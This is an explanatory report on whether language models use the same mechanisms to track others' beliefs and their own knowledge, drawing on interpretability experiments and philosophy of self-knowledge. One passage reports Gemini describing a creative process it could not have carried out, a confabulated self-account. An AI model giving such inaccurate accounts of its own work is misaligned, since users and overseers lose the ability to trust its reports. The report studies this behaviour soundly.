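# Do language models use the same machinery to track others' knowledge and their own?

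## Self-knowledge, belief tracking and what sharing machinery means

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People now ask these models about other minds and about the models themselves. After a short story about two children, a user can ask, "Where does Sally think the marble is?" Answering this takes *theory of mind*, or mindreading, which means attributing beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to an agent and using them to predict what the agent does. After the model gives the year of a treaty, the user can ask, "How sure are you of that date?" Answering that takes *metacognition*, which means monitoring one's own knowledge and performance, for example by judging how likely one's answer is to be right.

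Philosophers have long asked whether people use the same mechanism to know their own minds and other people's, as this report asks of language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), most philosophers since Descartes have thought that knowing one's own mind is very different from knowing anyone else's. Gilbert Ryle, one of a minority who disagree, argued in 1949 that the difference is at most one of degree, and that it arises because each person is always present to observe their own behaviour. The claim that people know their own mental states by the same means as they know other people's is called *self-other parity*.

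Writers on language models divide along similar lines. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, point to a functional similarity between the two abilities and suggest that better metacognition might help a model reason about other agents. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, attribute the difference between them to the special access people are thought to have to their own thoughts. Researchers can record every internal number in a language model and change it mid-sentence, which they can't do with a person. This makes the question somewhat easier, but the literature uses both "self" and "shared" in several senses, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from that.

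### Sally's marble

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the *false-belief task* in 1983 to find out when children understand that someone can believe something false. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child is asked where she will look. The right answer is the basket. A child who reports only where the marble is will say the box, so the task separates tracking a belief from tracking the world. Most children pass from about the age of four.

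Language models pass too, at least on the standard wording, but passing doesn't show how they reach their answers. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, separate the claim that a model's answers match human answers from the claim that it reaches them by the computation humans use. People often confuse the two when they say that a model "has" theory of mind. The paper draws a comparison with the mirror test, in which an animal that touches a dot on its own forehead counts as recognising its reflection. A robot built to lift its arm whenever a red dot comes into view would pass this test without recognising itself.

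Some reasons for doubt are particular to language models. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) note that such stories are common in training text, so a model may have memorised them or learned their template. They also cite a test on deliberately difficult stories, where two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, got 9% and 0% right. But adults also sometimes make mistakes on altered versions, so a low score does not by itself show that a model works differently from a person.

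### Confidence and ignorance

A model can state its confidence in writing ("I'm 90% sure"), or a researcher can measure it from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, such as "true" and "false" after a question about whether its answer was correct. The two measures often disagree. Steyvers and Peters report that the probabilities usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the written statements do, which suggests that a model can contain information about its own reliability that it does not express.

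*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A model that says 75% on many questions and gets three quarters of them right is well calibrated at that level. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort all *N* answers into *M* bins by confidence. In each bin, find the gap between the share of right answers, acc, and the average confidence, conf. Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

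$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*. Take 100 answers in three bins:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Middle | 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| High | 50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

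The error is 0.13, and most of it comes from overconfidence at the top of the scale. For comparison, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports an error of 0.07, using ten bins, for the smallest Llama 3.1 model on a multiple-choice exam before it was trained to be a chat assistant. After that training, in the usual chat format, the error was 0.17.

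An answerer can have a low calibration error and no self-knowledge. The answerer in the table got 52 questions out of 100 right. Suppose another gets the same score but says "52%" every time. Its calibration error is zero, but it lacks *sensitivity*, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. The common measure of sensitivity is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly picked right answer carries more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The "52%" answerer scores 0.5, while the overconfident one in the table scores about 0.70 if confidence is equal within each bin. Calibration and sensitivity also differ in real models. Steyvers and Peters plot results for GPT-3.5, an early chat model, which had an AUC of 0.78 on multiple-choice questions but was overconfident.

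The AUC partly reflects how good the model is at the task. To correct for this, psychologists also divide the sensitivity someone shows by the sensitivity their task performance would allow. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which the AUC and this ratio ranked the models in exactly opposite orders.

In the sense that matters to users, knowing that you don't know something also involves acting on it, by declining to answer, asking someone or looking the fact up. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports mixed findings on this. Some studies conclude that models lack this awareness, and others that they have usable access to it. In some cases, a model has an internal signal that it is likely to fail, but the signal doesn't change what the model does.

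### Introspective reports and privileged access

A model's stated confidence of 60% in a date could have different sources. It may come from the model's internal state, such as a weak trace of the fact. The statement is then an *introspective report*, a statement about one's own internal state which that state causes. Or the confidence may be a judgement about the question that any well-read stranger could make, for example that a question about an obscure treaty is hard for everybody.

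*Privileged access* is a way of knowing one's own states that an outside observer with the same public evidence lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia divides the traditional idea into two claims, that self-knowledge is especially secure and that people gain at least some of it by a method nobody else can use on them. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger. A hungry person knows they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by the person's face, words or blood sugar. For language models, Aoki and colleagues require that an observer who sees only the input and output text cannot reliably recover the quantity in question, and that the model can, because its internal states encode it.

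Two papers disagree about whether a model is introspecting when it infers its own *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its choice of words is. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposed a deliberately light definition of introspection, under which a model can qualify by reading its own output and correctly inferring its temperature. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) objected that anybody else could prompt the model, read the result and make the same guess. Aoki and colleagues recount experiments that support the objection. A model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and one told to write a factual sentence generally reported a low one, whatever the actual setting. A different model given the same text judged the temperature just as well.

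*Privileged Self-Access Matters* instead defines introspection as a process more reliable than any a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the network could in principle rerun it and work out whatever the model works out. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this definition as more compelling than the light one. It also narrows the term, using "introspection" for access to internal states and "self-modelling" for predictions about one's own behaviour, such as how one would respond in an imagined scenario.

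If a model can judge its own chances of being right better than any outsider can, this privileged access still doesn't show that it uses separate machinery to do so. It might, or it might apply to itself the same process that it applies to Sally, but with richer evidence, which is roughly how Ryle thought people know themselves.

### Looking inside the network

A typical language model splits text into *tokens*, roughly words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of *layers*, each of which adds to them, and the running total at each token's position is the *residual stream*. The layers contain *attention heads*, small units that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. For example, a head might carry "basket" from the line where Sally puts the marble away to the end of the question about her. After the last layer,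 the network turns the numbers at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called *activations*.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. Aoki and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream to tell, for example, positive sentences from negative ones, and the probes got 73% of test cases right on average across their datasets and models. Researchers also often score probes by AUC, which measures how often a positive case gets a higher reading than a negative one. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it.

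*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses an activation by copying it from one run into another and measuring the effect. Sahin and colleagues did this mainly in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model with 48 layers of 40 heads each. They wrote matched pairs of stories in which a character either looks away while an object moves or keeps watching. For each head, they replaced its output at the end of one story with its output at the end of the other, and measured how far the logits shifted towards the answer that the swap should produce. By separately varying whether the belief was out of date and what the right answer was, they found two groups of heads. Heads mostly in layers 29 to 35 signalled whether the character's belief still matched the world, and heads mostly in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the location.

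*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to see how its output changes. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations over many false-belief stories and subtract the average over true-belief stories. Sahin and colleagues removed this difference from the residual stream, just before the late heads, while the model processed false-belief stories. Those heads had been attending mainly to the place where the character last saw the object, but after the change they attended more to the place where it really was. Any large enough change to the activations will disturb a network, so such experiments need a comparison, usually a random direction of the same length.

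### Four things called "self"

The *reader's view* is the state of the world as the text presents it to the model. In Sally's story, this includes the marble being in the box. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes for the beliefs of a story's protagonist and of an all-seeing "oracle", which is the "self" in their title. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, likewise describes the result as a distinction between the protagonist and the model as omniscient reader. This is a reasonable use of "self", but a probe could find the reader's view even in a model that could not tell whether the dates it gave were right.

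Dates are part of *stored knowledge*, which is what the network can recall from training rather than what the prompt tells it. In a story where the French government has moved the capital to Lyon, the reader's view is that the capital is Lyon, while the network's stored knowledge is still that it is Paris. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work in which models followed such contradicting text to varying degrees, so an experiment that measures either the reader's view or stored knowledge has not measured the other.

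*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tests whether models can track what the *character addressed as "you"* knows. The model plays a text game set in a room full of containers. Sometimes "you" leave while other characters stay behind, so what "you" last saw in the bag may be out of date. The right move is then to ask a teammate, which loses half a point. If "you" were there for the last change, the right move is to pass. Recent models that had to act without first reasoning in writing matched people at judging what a teammate knew, but none did notably better than chance at judging what "you" knew. Both tasks used the same kind of text, so the models' skill at following a story did not carry over to the character called "you". This failure is weak evidence about dates, because the game doesn't test any fact learned in training.

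A chat format marks one speaker's turns as the model's own, and that speaker is the *assistant role*. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six models a question with a proposed answer, placing it in either the assistant's turn or the user's. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, depending on how they asked for it. The model's stored knowledge was the same in both conditions, so the gap has to do with the role. Finding that models are overconfident about "their own" answers in this sense therefore doesn't show how well they can tell what they know.

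### Four things called "shared"

In the weakest sense, two abilities share something if they *rise and fall together*, meaning that models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. The evidence is a correlation across models or across stages of training. Ackerman tested 28 models. Among those acting without written reasoning, scores on the different tasks about other characters generally correlated with each other, but self-knowledge scores correlated with none of them. This could suggest separate machinery, but no model did much better than chance on self-knowledge, which left little variation to correlate with other scores. The contrast also largely faded with written reasoning. A strong correlation would have been hard to interpret too, because newer and larger models tend to improve at many things at once, so one would first have to control for general ability.

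Two abilities may also have *overlapping directions*. The network might represent "Sally is wrong about this" and "my answer is likely to be wrong" along similar lines in activation space. Researchers can test for this by training a probe on one kind of case and testing it on the other, or by steering one with a direction taken from the other. Sahin and colleagues carried out the steering version with beliefs, photographs and computer code. A photograph taken before an object moved still shows it in the old place. Similarly, a Python variable can hold a copy of a list's old contents, or it can follow every later change to the list. On belief stories, the photograph direction shifted the answer by 23.2 logits relative to a random direction, slightly more than the belief direction (20.9) and well above the code direction (15.6). Transfer to code was weaker, with the belief direction producing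 36% of the effect of code's own. Overlap is therefore a matter of degree, and finding it doesn't establish what the shared direction represents. Here it seems to be something like "this representation no longer matches the world", which applies to both old photographs and mistaken people.

*Common components* is the stronger claim that the same heads or layers causally contribute to both tasks. Patching or disabling them should change both abilities while leaving unrelated ones alone. Across all 1,920 heads in the Qwen model, the effects of patching on the out-of-date signal correlated at 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and at 0.90 between beliefs and code. Unrelated abilities need testing too, because for the heads that fetch the answer, Sahin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between belief stories and a control story with no character or photograph. Any two tasks that end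 in naming something probably share heads like these, so finding that "basket" and "70%" both pass through them would tell us almost nothing about self-knowledge.

Self-other parity requires *the same computation run on different inputs*. Equal outputs are not enough to show this. Hu and colleagues give the example of multiplication, where one system may carry out the steps and another may look up the product in a table. For self and other, the claim would be that the network has one procedure, perhaps for estimating whether an agent has had access to a fact, and runs it on Sally in one case and on the model itself in the other. To support this claim, researchers would have to match the intermediate results step by step, then patch one from the self task into the task about another agent and get the effect expected if the procedure is shared. The model should also make the same kinds of mistake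 in both tasks. Shared components would not be sufficient evidence, because a single attention head can take part in two quite different procedures. They may not be necessary either, since training could build the same procedure twice in different places. Sahin and colleagues have gone some way towards such evidence for beliefs, photographs and code, but none of their tasks includes questions about the model itself.

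Which of these senses holds matters for training. Chat training already changes how models judge their own answers. In the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared, it raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and calibration error by 0.13. If a model's confidence in its own answers and its judgements about other people's knowledge depend on shared components, training that inflates its confidence might also make it overestimate what its users know. Training it to understand its users better might also shift its confidence in itself, for better or worse. If the two abilities were only correlated across models, there would be no reason to expect either effect. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found that a related trait can change separately from theory of mind. When they removed the effect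 of safety training, models attributed more of a mind to themselves, but their theory-of-mind scores did not change significantly. Claiming to have a mind is different, though, from knowing which of one's answers are right.

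## The view that one faculty reads all minds, including one's own

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle argued that people can find out the same sorts of things about themselves as about others, and that "the methods of finding them out are much the same". He even thought some things were easier to find out about somebody else. Alex Byrne, reviewing *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, admits that these passages can look absurd. A man might have to look back over his conduct to learn that he is a coward, but he doesn't have to watch himself to know that he is thinking about the weather. Ryle replied that the man can listen to himself, because talking silently in his head is evidence of his thoughts, much as talking aloud is evidence of them for everybody else.

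But knowing one's own mind doesn't feel like working anything out, and the psychologist Alison Gopnik tried to explain why. In *How we know our minds* (1993), she argued that adults are wrong to think they know their own states straight from experience and only infer other people's, partly because young children make similar mistakes about both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) recounts her explanation of the feeling, which she called an "illusion of expertise". A chess master seems simply to see that a move is strong, and an experienced doctor seems to see that a patient has cancer, but both rely on a lot of theory that they no longer notice using. Similarly, everyone is an expert at working out what people think, so they conclude "I want to go home" without noticing the reasoning behind it. If Gopnik is right, the feeling of directness is no evidence of how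 people know their own minds.

### Carruthers's argument

The philosopher Peter Carruthers developed the most detailed version of the view. Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argued that people know their own attitudes by turning their mindreading on themselves. An *attitude* here is a state directed at some claim or course of action, such as believing that it is raining or deciding to leave. He later named his account the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory. The argument runs roughly as follows:

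1. Humans have a mental faculty for mindreading, which evolved because it helped them to understand and predict one another.
2. To interpret a smile or a spoken phrase, this faculty needs what the senses deliver. It therefore receives sensory information, including mental images and inner speech, which the brain makes available to many of its systems at once.
3. It has no other source of information about attitudes. No channel carries a belief or decision to it directly from the system that formed it.
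4. The same faculty produces all of a person's knowledge of attitudes, whoever has them.
5. So a person can learn what they themselves believe or have decided only by interpreting sensory evidence, as they do with other people.

Suppose a woman hears herself think, "I'd better ring him tonight." On this account, her mindreading faculty infers from the sentence that she has decided to ring, so quickly that she doesn't notice the inference. The sentence is evidence of her decision, not the decision itself. Carruthers accepts the strange consequence that hardly any attitudes are conscious.

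The argument depends mostly on step 3. A faculty that evolved for reading other people could later have acquired a direct link to its owner's beliefs. Carruthers argues that accounts that include such a link make evolutionary predictions that the data don't support, but his main evidence is that people make mistakes about themselves that a direct link should prevent.

Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek objected that mindreading needs access to one's own beliefs anyway. For example, an observer who knows that Louise is an expert on British history concludes that she knows the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. This requires the observer to use their own belief about the date. If the mindreading faculty can access that belief and attribute it to Louise, it should be able to attribute it to the observer just as easily. Byrne replies that "access to a belief" can mean either having what one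 believes (that the battle was in 1066) or knowing that one believes it, and that attributing the belief to Louise requires only the first. The same confusion could easily arise with language models. A model that uses the date 1066 to predict what Louise will say has recalled the date, but it need not represent itself as knowing it.

Another objection concerns inner speech. A philosopher commenting on Carruthers's essay *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...* (2011) asks how a person who hears "fees should not rise" in their head could be justified in concluding that they believe it. The person would first have to learn that their inner speech usually matches their beliefs, which seems to require some other way of checking those beliefs. A defender could answer that people learn from others that sincere speech usually expresses belief, then apply the rule to themselves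 and check it against what they go on to do.

### More evidence but no direct access

In *Introspection: Divided and Partly Eliminated* (2009), Carruthers holds that people know their own judgements and decisions by interpretation, not introspection. He makes an exception for what they see and imagine, bodily sensations and emotional feelings, to which he assumes they have introspective access. Other defenders of parity make different exceptions. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people cannot observe the causes of their own behaviour, made a large exception.

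| | Known much as we know it in others | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ryle | Mental states in general, mainly from behaviour | Twinges, tickles and silent speech |
| Nisbett and Wilson | Why one acts, or holds an attitude | The attitudes themselves and current sensations |
| Gopnik | Beliefs, desires and pretence | A vague sense of internal activity, and some first-person evidence |
| Carruthers | Beliefs, judgements, decisions and intentions | Perceptions, images, inner speech and feelings |

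The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from such exceptions that complete parity is probably impossible to defend. This does little to weaken Carruthers's position, since he claims parity only for attitudes.

Carruthers also accepts that people often have more evidence about their own attitudes than anyone else does, since nobody else can hear their inner speech. But he denies that they can know an attitude without interpreting such evidence. Byrne separates whether people must interpret evidence from how reliable they are. People can judge directly by sight that an object is red and still be wrong, and someone might interpret their own beliefs very reliably because the relevant evidence is so easy for them to get. Carruthers adds that more evidence doesn't always lead to better conclusions. So showing that people know their own beliefs better than strangers do would not refute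 him. The advantage would have to persist when the stranger had the same evidence, and no experimenter can give a stranger access to a person's inner speech.

### Made-up reasons

Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own mind *confabulation*. In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known experiment, shoppers chose the best of several identical pairs of stockings and explained their choice. A pair's position on the table strongly influenced which one people picked. Shoppers didn't mention position, and they denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. In another study, participants rated a supposed job applicant. Hearing that the applicant had spilled coffee during the interview greatly affected how flexible they thought the applicant was, but they were unaware of the effect.

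Nisbett and his colleagues also asked outside observers what would influence such judgements. The observers' guesses closely matched the participants' explanations of their own behaviour. Participants who could observe the real causes should have done better than people who were guessing. But these studies are about causes, so Carruthers's claim about attitudes needs other evidence. A shopper could know directly that she prefers the pair on the right and still have to guess why, which is what Nisbett and Wilson believed.

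*Choice blindness*, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported in 2005, comes closer. A participant looks at photographs of two faces and points to the one they find more attractive. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give them the photograph they rejected and asks why they chose it. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had. They were wrong about which face they had preferred as well as why. However, a participant may have forgotten a slight preference or come to like the face they were handed.

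Split-brain patients have had surgery, usually for severe epilepsy, that cuts the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In most of them, the left half controls speech. Experimenters can show an instruction such as "Walk!" to the right half alone. In a case that Carruthers uses, the patient stood up to leave, and when the experimenter asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. The speaking half of his brain had not seen the instruction, so his mistake is unsurprising. The case matters to Carruthers because the patient reported a present intention and, as Carruthers describes it, did so as immediately as anyone reports a real one.

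Carruthers also draws on many experiments in which people write essays against their own opinions. For example, students who oppose a rise in tuition fees write an essay in favour of it. The experimenter reminds some of them that they have already agreed to take part, so they feel they have little choice. The others sign a statement that they are taking part freely. Both groups usually argue equally well, but only the students who felt free later report more favourable opinions of the rise, sometimes even mild support. Carruthers thinks that these students' mindreading faculty registers that they chose to do something bad, which feels unpleasant. They then try out possible answers to the questionnaire and pick one that relieves the feeling. If the question had brought their real belief to mind, and they had direct access to it, they would have known that the answer was a lie and felt worse.

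The obvious alternative is that the students really changed their minds. Carruthers replies that their attitudes don't shift unless they get the chance to express an opinion. If the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, they play down its importance and then report the same opposition as before. This is good evidence that they had not changed their minds before the questions began. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that answering changes the belief, which would make the report true when the student gives it.

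### Whether people can tell the difference

The standard reply is that errors in some cases don't show that people lack direct access in others. People might use mindreading on themselves when they have to explain something puzzling, but know their ordinary thoughts directly. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich hold a view of this kind, as does Alvin Goldman. *Confabulation does not undermine introspection for propositional attitudes* (Andreotta, 2019) is a later defence of introspection against the same evidence.

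Carruthers answers that anyone who believes in two methods must say when people use each, and that nobody has done so in a way that fits the data. Many of the errors concern everyday thoughts that people should have been paying attention to. A student asked directly about their opinion on tuition fees seems an ideal case for direct access, if it ever happens.

He also argues that people who confabulate believe they are introspecting, so the feeling of direct access cannot show which method they are using. He explains the feeling by two rules that he thinks the mindreading faculty follows. It treats anyone who thinks they are in a mental state as being in it, and anyone who thinks they are not as not being in it. These rules are useful shortcuts for interpreting what others say about themselves, but they also affect how the faculty handles evidence about its owner. When another person's remark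 is ambiguous or may be a lie, the faculty prompts a second look, and the listener notices that they are interpreting. The faculty almost always accepts its first interpretation of the owner's inner speech.

Fiala and Nichols (2009), in *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, object that nobody had asked confabulating participants whether they thought they were introspecting. Their recorded remarks suggest they were often unsure. One participant, asked why he had taken more electric shock than average, began, "Gee, I don't really know." People who have acted on a hypnotic suggestion typically say at first that they don't know why. In footage of a split-brain patient called Joe, an experimenter shows a saw to his right hemisphere and a hammer to his left. Joe draws a saw with his left hand but says he was shown a hammer. Asked why he drew the saw, he answers, "I dunno." If confabulation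 comes with low confidence and ordinary self-reports with high confidence, two different mechanisms may produce them.

Fiala and Nichols acknowledge that these are anecdotes. All three also involve a strange question about one's own behaviour, which might lower anyone's confidence however they arrive at the answer. A better test compares true and false self-reports given in answer to the same question. Johansson and colleagues did this in 2006 with their participants' comments about the photographs. They found very few differences between the reasons people gave for their real choices and those they gave after a swap. This supports Carruthers's claim that people can't tell true self-reports from false ones, at least when they report their reasons. A defender of direct access could still say that people make up their reasons in both conditions and know their beliefs in some other way.

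### The same view of a language model

Applied to language models, this view holds that a model judges its own answer as it would judge anyone else's, from the question and the text. If asked how sure it is that a treaty dates from 1648, the model considers how hard the question is, how plausible the date looks, and any written reasoning, which serves as its inner speech. It would do the same if a historian had given the date. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* aligns its light definition of introspection with accounts in which people apply their theory of mind to themselves.

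That paper also contains a case much like the stockings. Google's Gemini wrote a short poem about elephants, then described its creative process in six steps, from brainstorming to revision, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. The paper explains this as imitation of the accounts human writers give of their work. Someone who knew nothing about Gemini could have written the same description.

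Carruthers's first step has a fairly natural equivalent in training. To predict text, a network has to anticipate what many different writers will say, which often depends on what they know. The task doesn't require the network to report on its own state. A chat model could then apply what it learned about writers to the assistant it plays.

Step 3 is harder to apply to language models because their design doesn't cut off their judgements from their stored knowledge. When a model answers a question about its confidence, attention heads can draw on activations from the point where it produced the date. Those activations may contain more than the words it chose, such as how close another date came to being selected. Experiments are needed to find out whether the model has learned to use that information, and the one-faculty view makes three relevant predictions.

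If a model judges its answers only by reading them, a well-informed outsider, such as a second model that sees the same question, answer and written reasoning, should judge them equally well. If the first model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.80, the outsider should score about 0.80 on the same answers. A score of 0.70 would count against the view, but only if the outsider knew as much about the subject, since a judge who knows less history will mark history answers less accurately. Defenders of the view also have to accept that the model's activations are not just more evidence for it to interpret, or they could explain away any advantage the model had. A tie would support the view less strongly than a gap would count against it, because the model might have a separate route to its own states that is no more accurate than reading the text. Gopnik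 makes an exception for a vague sense of internal activity, and models that can detect a change to their activations without identifying it may have something similar.

If this view is right, training that makes a model better at judging what others know should also make it better at judging what it knows itself, and damage to one ability should damage the other. Carruthers faces a similar test in humans, because some researchers think that in autism and schizophrenia one ability can fail while the other survives. In tests on models, the two tasks have to offer similar amounts of evidence, because a one-word answer reveals little about what its writer knows, whether the writer is the model itself or someone else. An intervention that removed one ability and left the other intact on tasks matched in this way would be hard to reconcile with the view.

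Finally, if this view is right, a model should make the same kinds of mistake about itself and about others. If it overrates long, fluent answers from a historian, it should overrate its own long, fluent answers. It need not be equally confident in both cases. Carruthers's two rules imply that we question our judgments about ourselves less, so a single faculty is compatible with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in answers placed in the assistant's turn. It would be harder to explain a model that doubted its own answers where its stored knowledge had gaps, but doubted an equally capable model's answers based only on how obscure the question sounded.

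## The view that self-knowledge has its own route

A model that doubted its own answers exactly where its knowledge had gaps would fit better with a rival family of views, on which people can know their own minds without mindreading. Their defenders disagree about how. Some propose a dedicated mechanism, some think people find out what they believe by thinking about the world, and others think people know their own minds first and use them as a model of other people's.

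### Copying a belief

People can say what they are thinking even when they are sitting still and doing nothing. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich find it absurd to suppose that people infer this from their own behaviour. They cite an experiment in which people decided whether two letters, such as R and P, were in alphabetical order. Participants reported running through part of the alphabet in their heads, and the time they took correlated with the number of letters they reported. This is good evidence against inference from outward behaviour, but weaker evidence against Carruthers, because reciting letters silently is inner speech, and he accepts that people can hear their inner speech.

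Nichols and Stich propose a *monitoring mechanism*. They picture a person's beliefs as representations, not necessarily sentence-like, in a "Belief Box". The box stands for everything that plays the causal role of a belief, wherever it is in the brain. The mechanism copies a belief *p* from the box into the frame "I believe that ___" and puts the result back as a new belief. A similar process handles desires and intentions. A computer could easily do this with representations in its memory. They argue that if the mindreading faculty had access to the contents of the box, it would not need its knowledge of how minds work to identify the person's beliefs, so there is no reason to involve that faculty.

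The mechanism detects a person's own mental states but doesn't reason about them. Mindreading detects other people's states and does the reasoning about anyone's, such as working out what caused an action. This division lets Nichols and Stich accept much of the evidence that people make up reasons for what they do. In the experiment with electric shocks, some participants took a placebo and were told it would cause palpitations. They put up with stronger shocks, and most denied that the information had made any difference. They were wrong about a cause, which is a mistake in reasoning, but they may still have known what they believed and felt.

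Choice blindness and the tuition-fee essays are harder to explain this way, because participants seem to be wrong about the attitudes themselves. Nichols and Stich allow that mindreading can also produce beliefs of the form "I believe that *p*", which may conflict with the mechanism's output. They leave open which belief then determines what the person says. The theory can therefore accommodate almost any mistake, which is why Carruthers presses its defenders to say when people use each method.

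### Looking at the world

The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about international affairs, not about yourself. Philosophers call this feature of self-knowledge *transparency*. Byrne develops it in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011), where he treats the last step as an inference:

$$\frac{p}{\text{I believe that } p}$$

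Anyone who makes this inference reaches a true conclusion, because nobody can reason from a premise without believing it. It still looks like a terrible argument, since most facts hold whether or not anyone believes them, so *p* is no evidence that I believe it. The inference works even for unfounded beliefs. A man who believes a fortune-teller's promise that he will meet a beautiful stranger can correctly conclude that he believes it.

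The inference doesn't work for other people, since many things are true that André doesn't believe. Byrne can therefore explain why people know their own beliefs better than other people's, and why they know them by a method that works only on themselves. The method requires only the concept of belief and the abilities people already use to find things out, so Byrne doesn't need to propose an extra mechanism. It also works for facts learned long ago. Someone who recalls that Obama was born in Hawaii can conclude that they believe it without reviewing the evidence again.

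Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that asking oneself whether *p* may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. This matters less when people are asked for something like the name of a capital, which they can rarely work out on the spot, than it does for language models, which can produce a plausible date for a treaty absent from their training data.

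Goldman objected that the method doesn't extend to other attitudes. Asking whether your team won yesterday won't tell you whether you hope they did. Gordon (2007), in *Ascent Routines for Propositional Attitudes*, answers that people can report any attitude with what he calls an *ascent routine*, in which they rerun the process that would produce a simpler remark. For belief, the remark is "They won". For hope, it might be something like "Let them have won!" Goldman's objection matters little here, because questions about what someone knows are close to questions about belief.

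### Using one's own mind as a model

Simulation theory is mainly a theory of how people understand others. To guess a chess opponent's next move, I imagine being in her position, use my own decision-making to choose a move, and attribute that choice to her. I don't need general rules about how chess players think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) compares this to predicting how an aeroplane will fly by testing a model of it instead of calculating from aerodynamics.

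Goldman's version has three stages. Suppose I know Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. First, I imagine believing both, and my own reasoning produces the imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching television. I then introspect this state and recognise it as a belief. Finally, I attribute it to Tom. Goldman uses "introspection" to mean a process that takes a state's neural properties as input and gives its type as output. On his account, people can't read other minds this way unless they can already detect states in their own.

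Gordon leaves out the middle stage. While imagining being Tom, I ask whether Fido enjoys television, and the answer is Tom's belief. This is the ascent routine again, from Tom's point of view. Gordon adds in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World* that people start by treating the facts as the same for everyone. If there is a puddle ahead, I expect a stranger to walk round it because I would. If he is staring at his phone, I leave the puddle out of the facts I use to predict his route. I can then allow for his ignorance without representing anybody's beliefs. Gordon's version depends on one's own view of the world but not on knowing one's own mind.

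Both versions predict egocentric errors. To simulate someone who knows less than I do, I have to set aside what I know, which takes effort. When I fail, I attribute my own knowledge to them.

### Feelings of knowing

The philosopher Joëlle Proust thinks a simpler kind of self-monitoring needs no concept of belief or knowledge. In *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019), she separates procedural metacognition, which works through feelings, from conceptual metacognition, which uses beliefs about oneself and the task. Feelings of knowing and uncertainty arise from how a mental process is going, for example how soon an answer starts to come and how many alternatives compete with it. These feelings influence whether a person or animal answers, gives up or asks for help.

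Proust's evidence includes an experiment in which rats judged which smell was dominant in a mixture. During the several seconds before the reward arrived, a rat could abandon the trial and start another, and the rats tended to do so when they were uncertain. The same mixture sometimes led to right choices and sometimes to wrong ones, with different levels of confidence, so the rats weren't just reacting to how hard the mixture was. The activity of about 20% of the neurons in one frontal brain area predicted whether the choice was correct. In another study, by Proust and two colleagues, three-year-olds sensibly skipped visual questions they were unsure of, and how well they did this didn't correlate with their scores on false-belief tasks. This result is only suggestive, because tests on three-year-olds are noisy.

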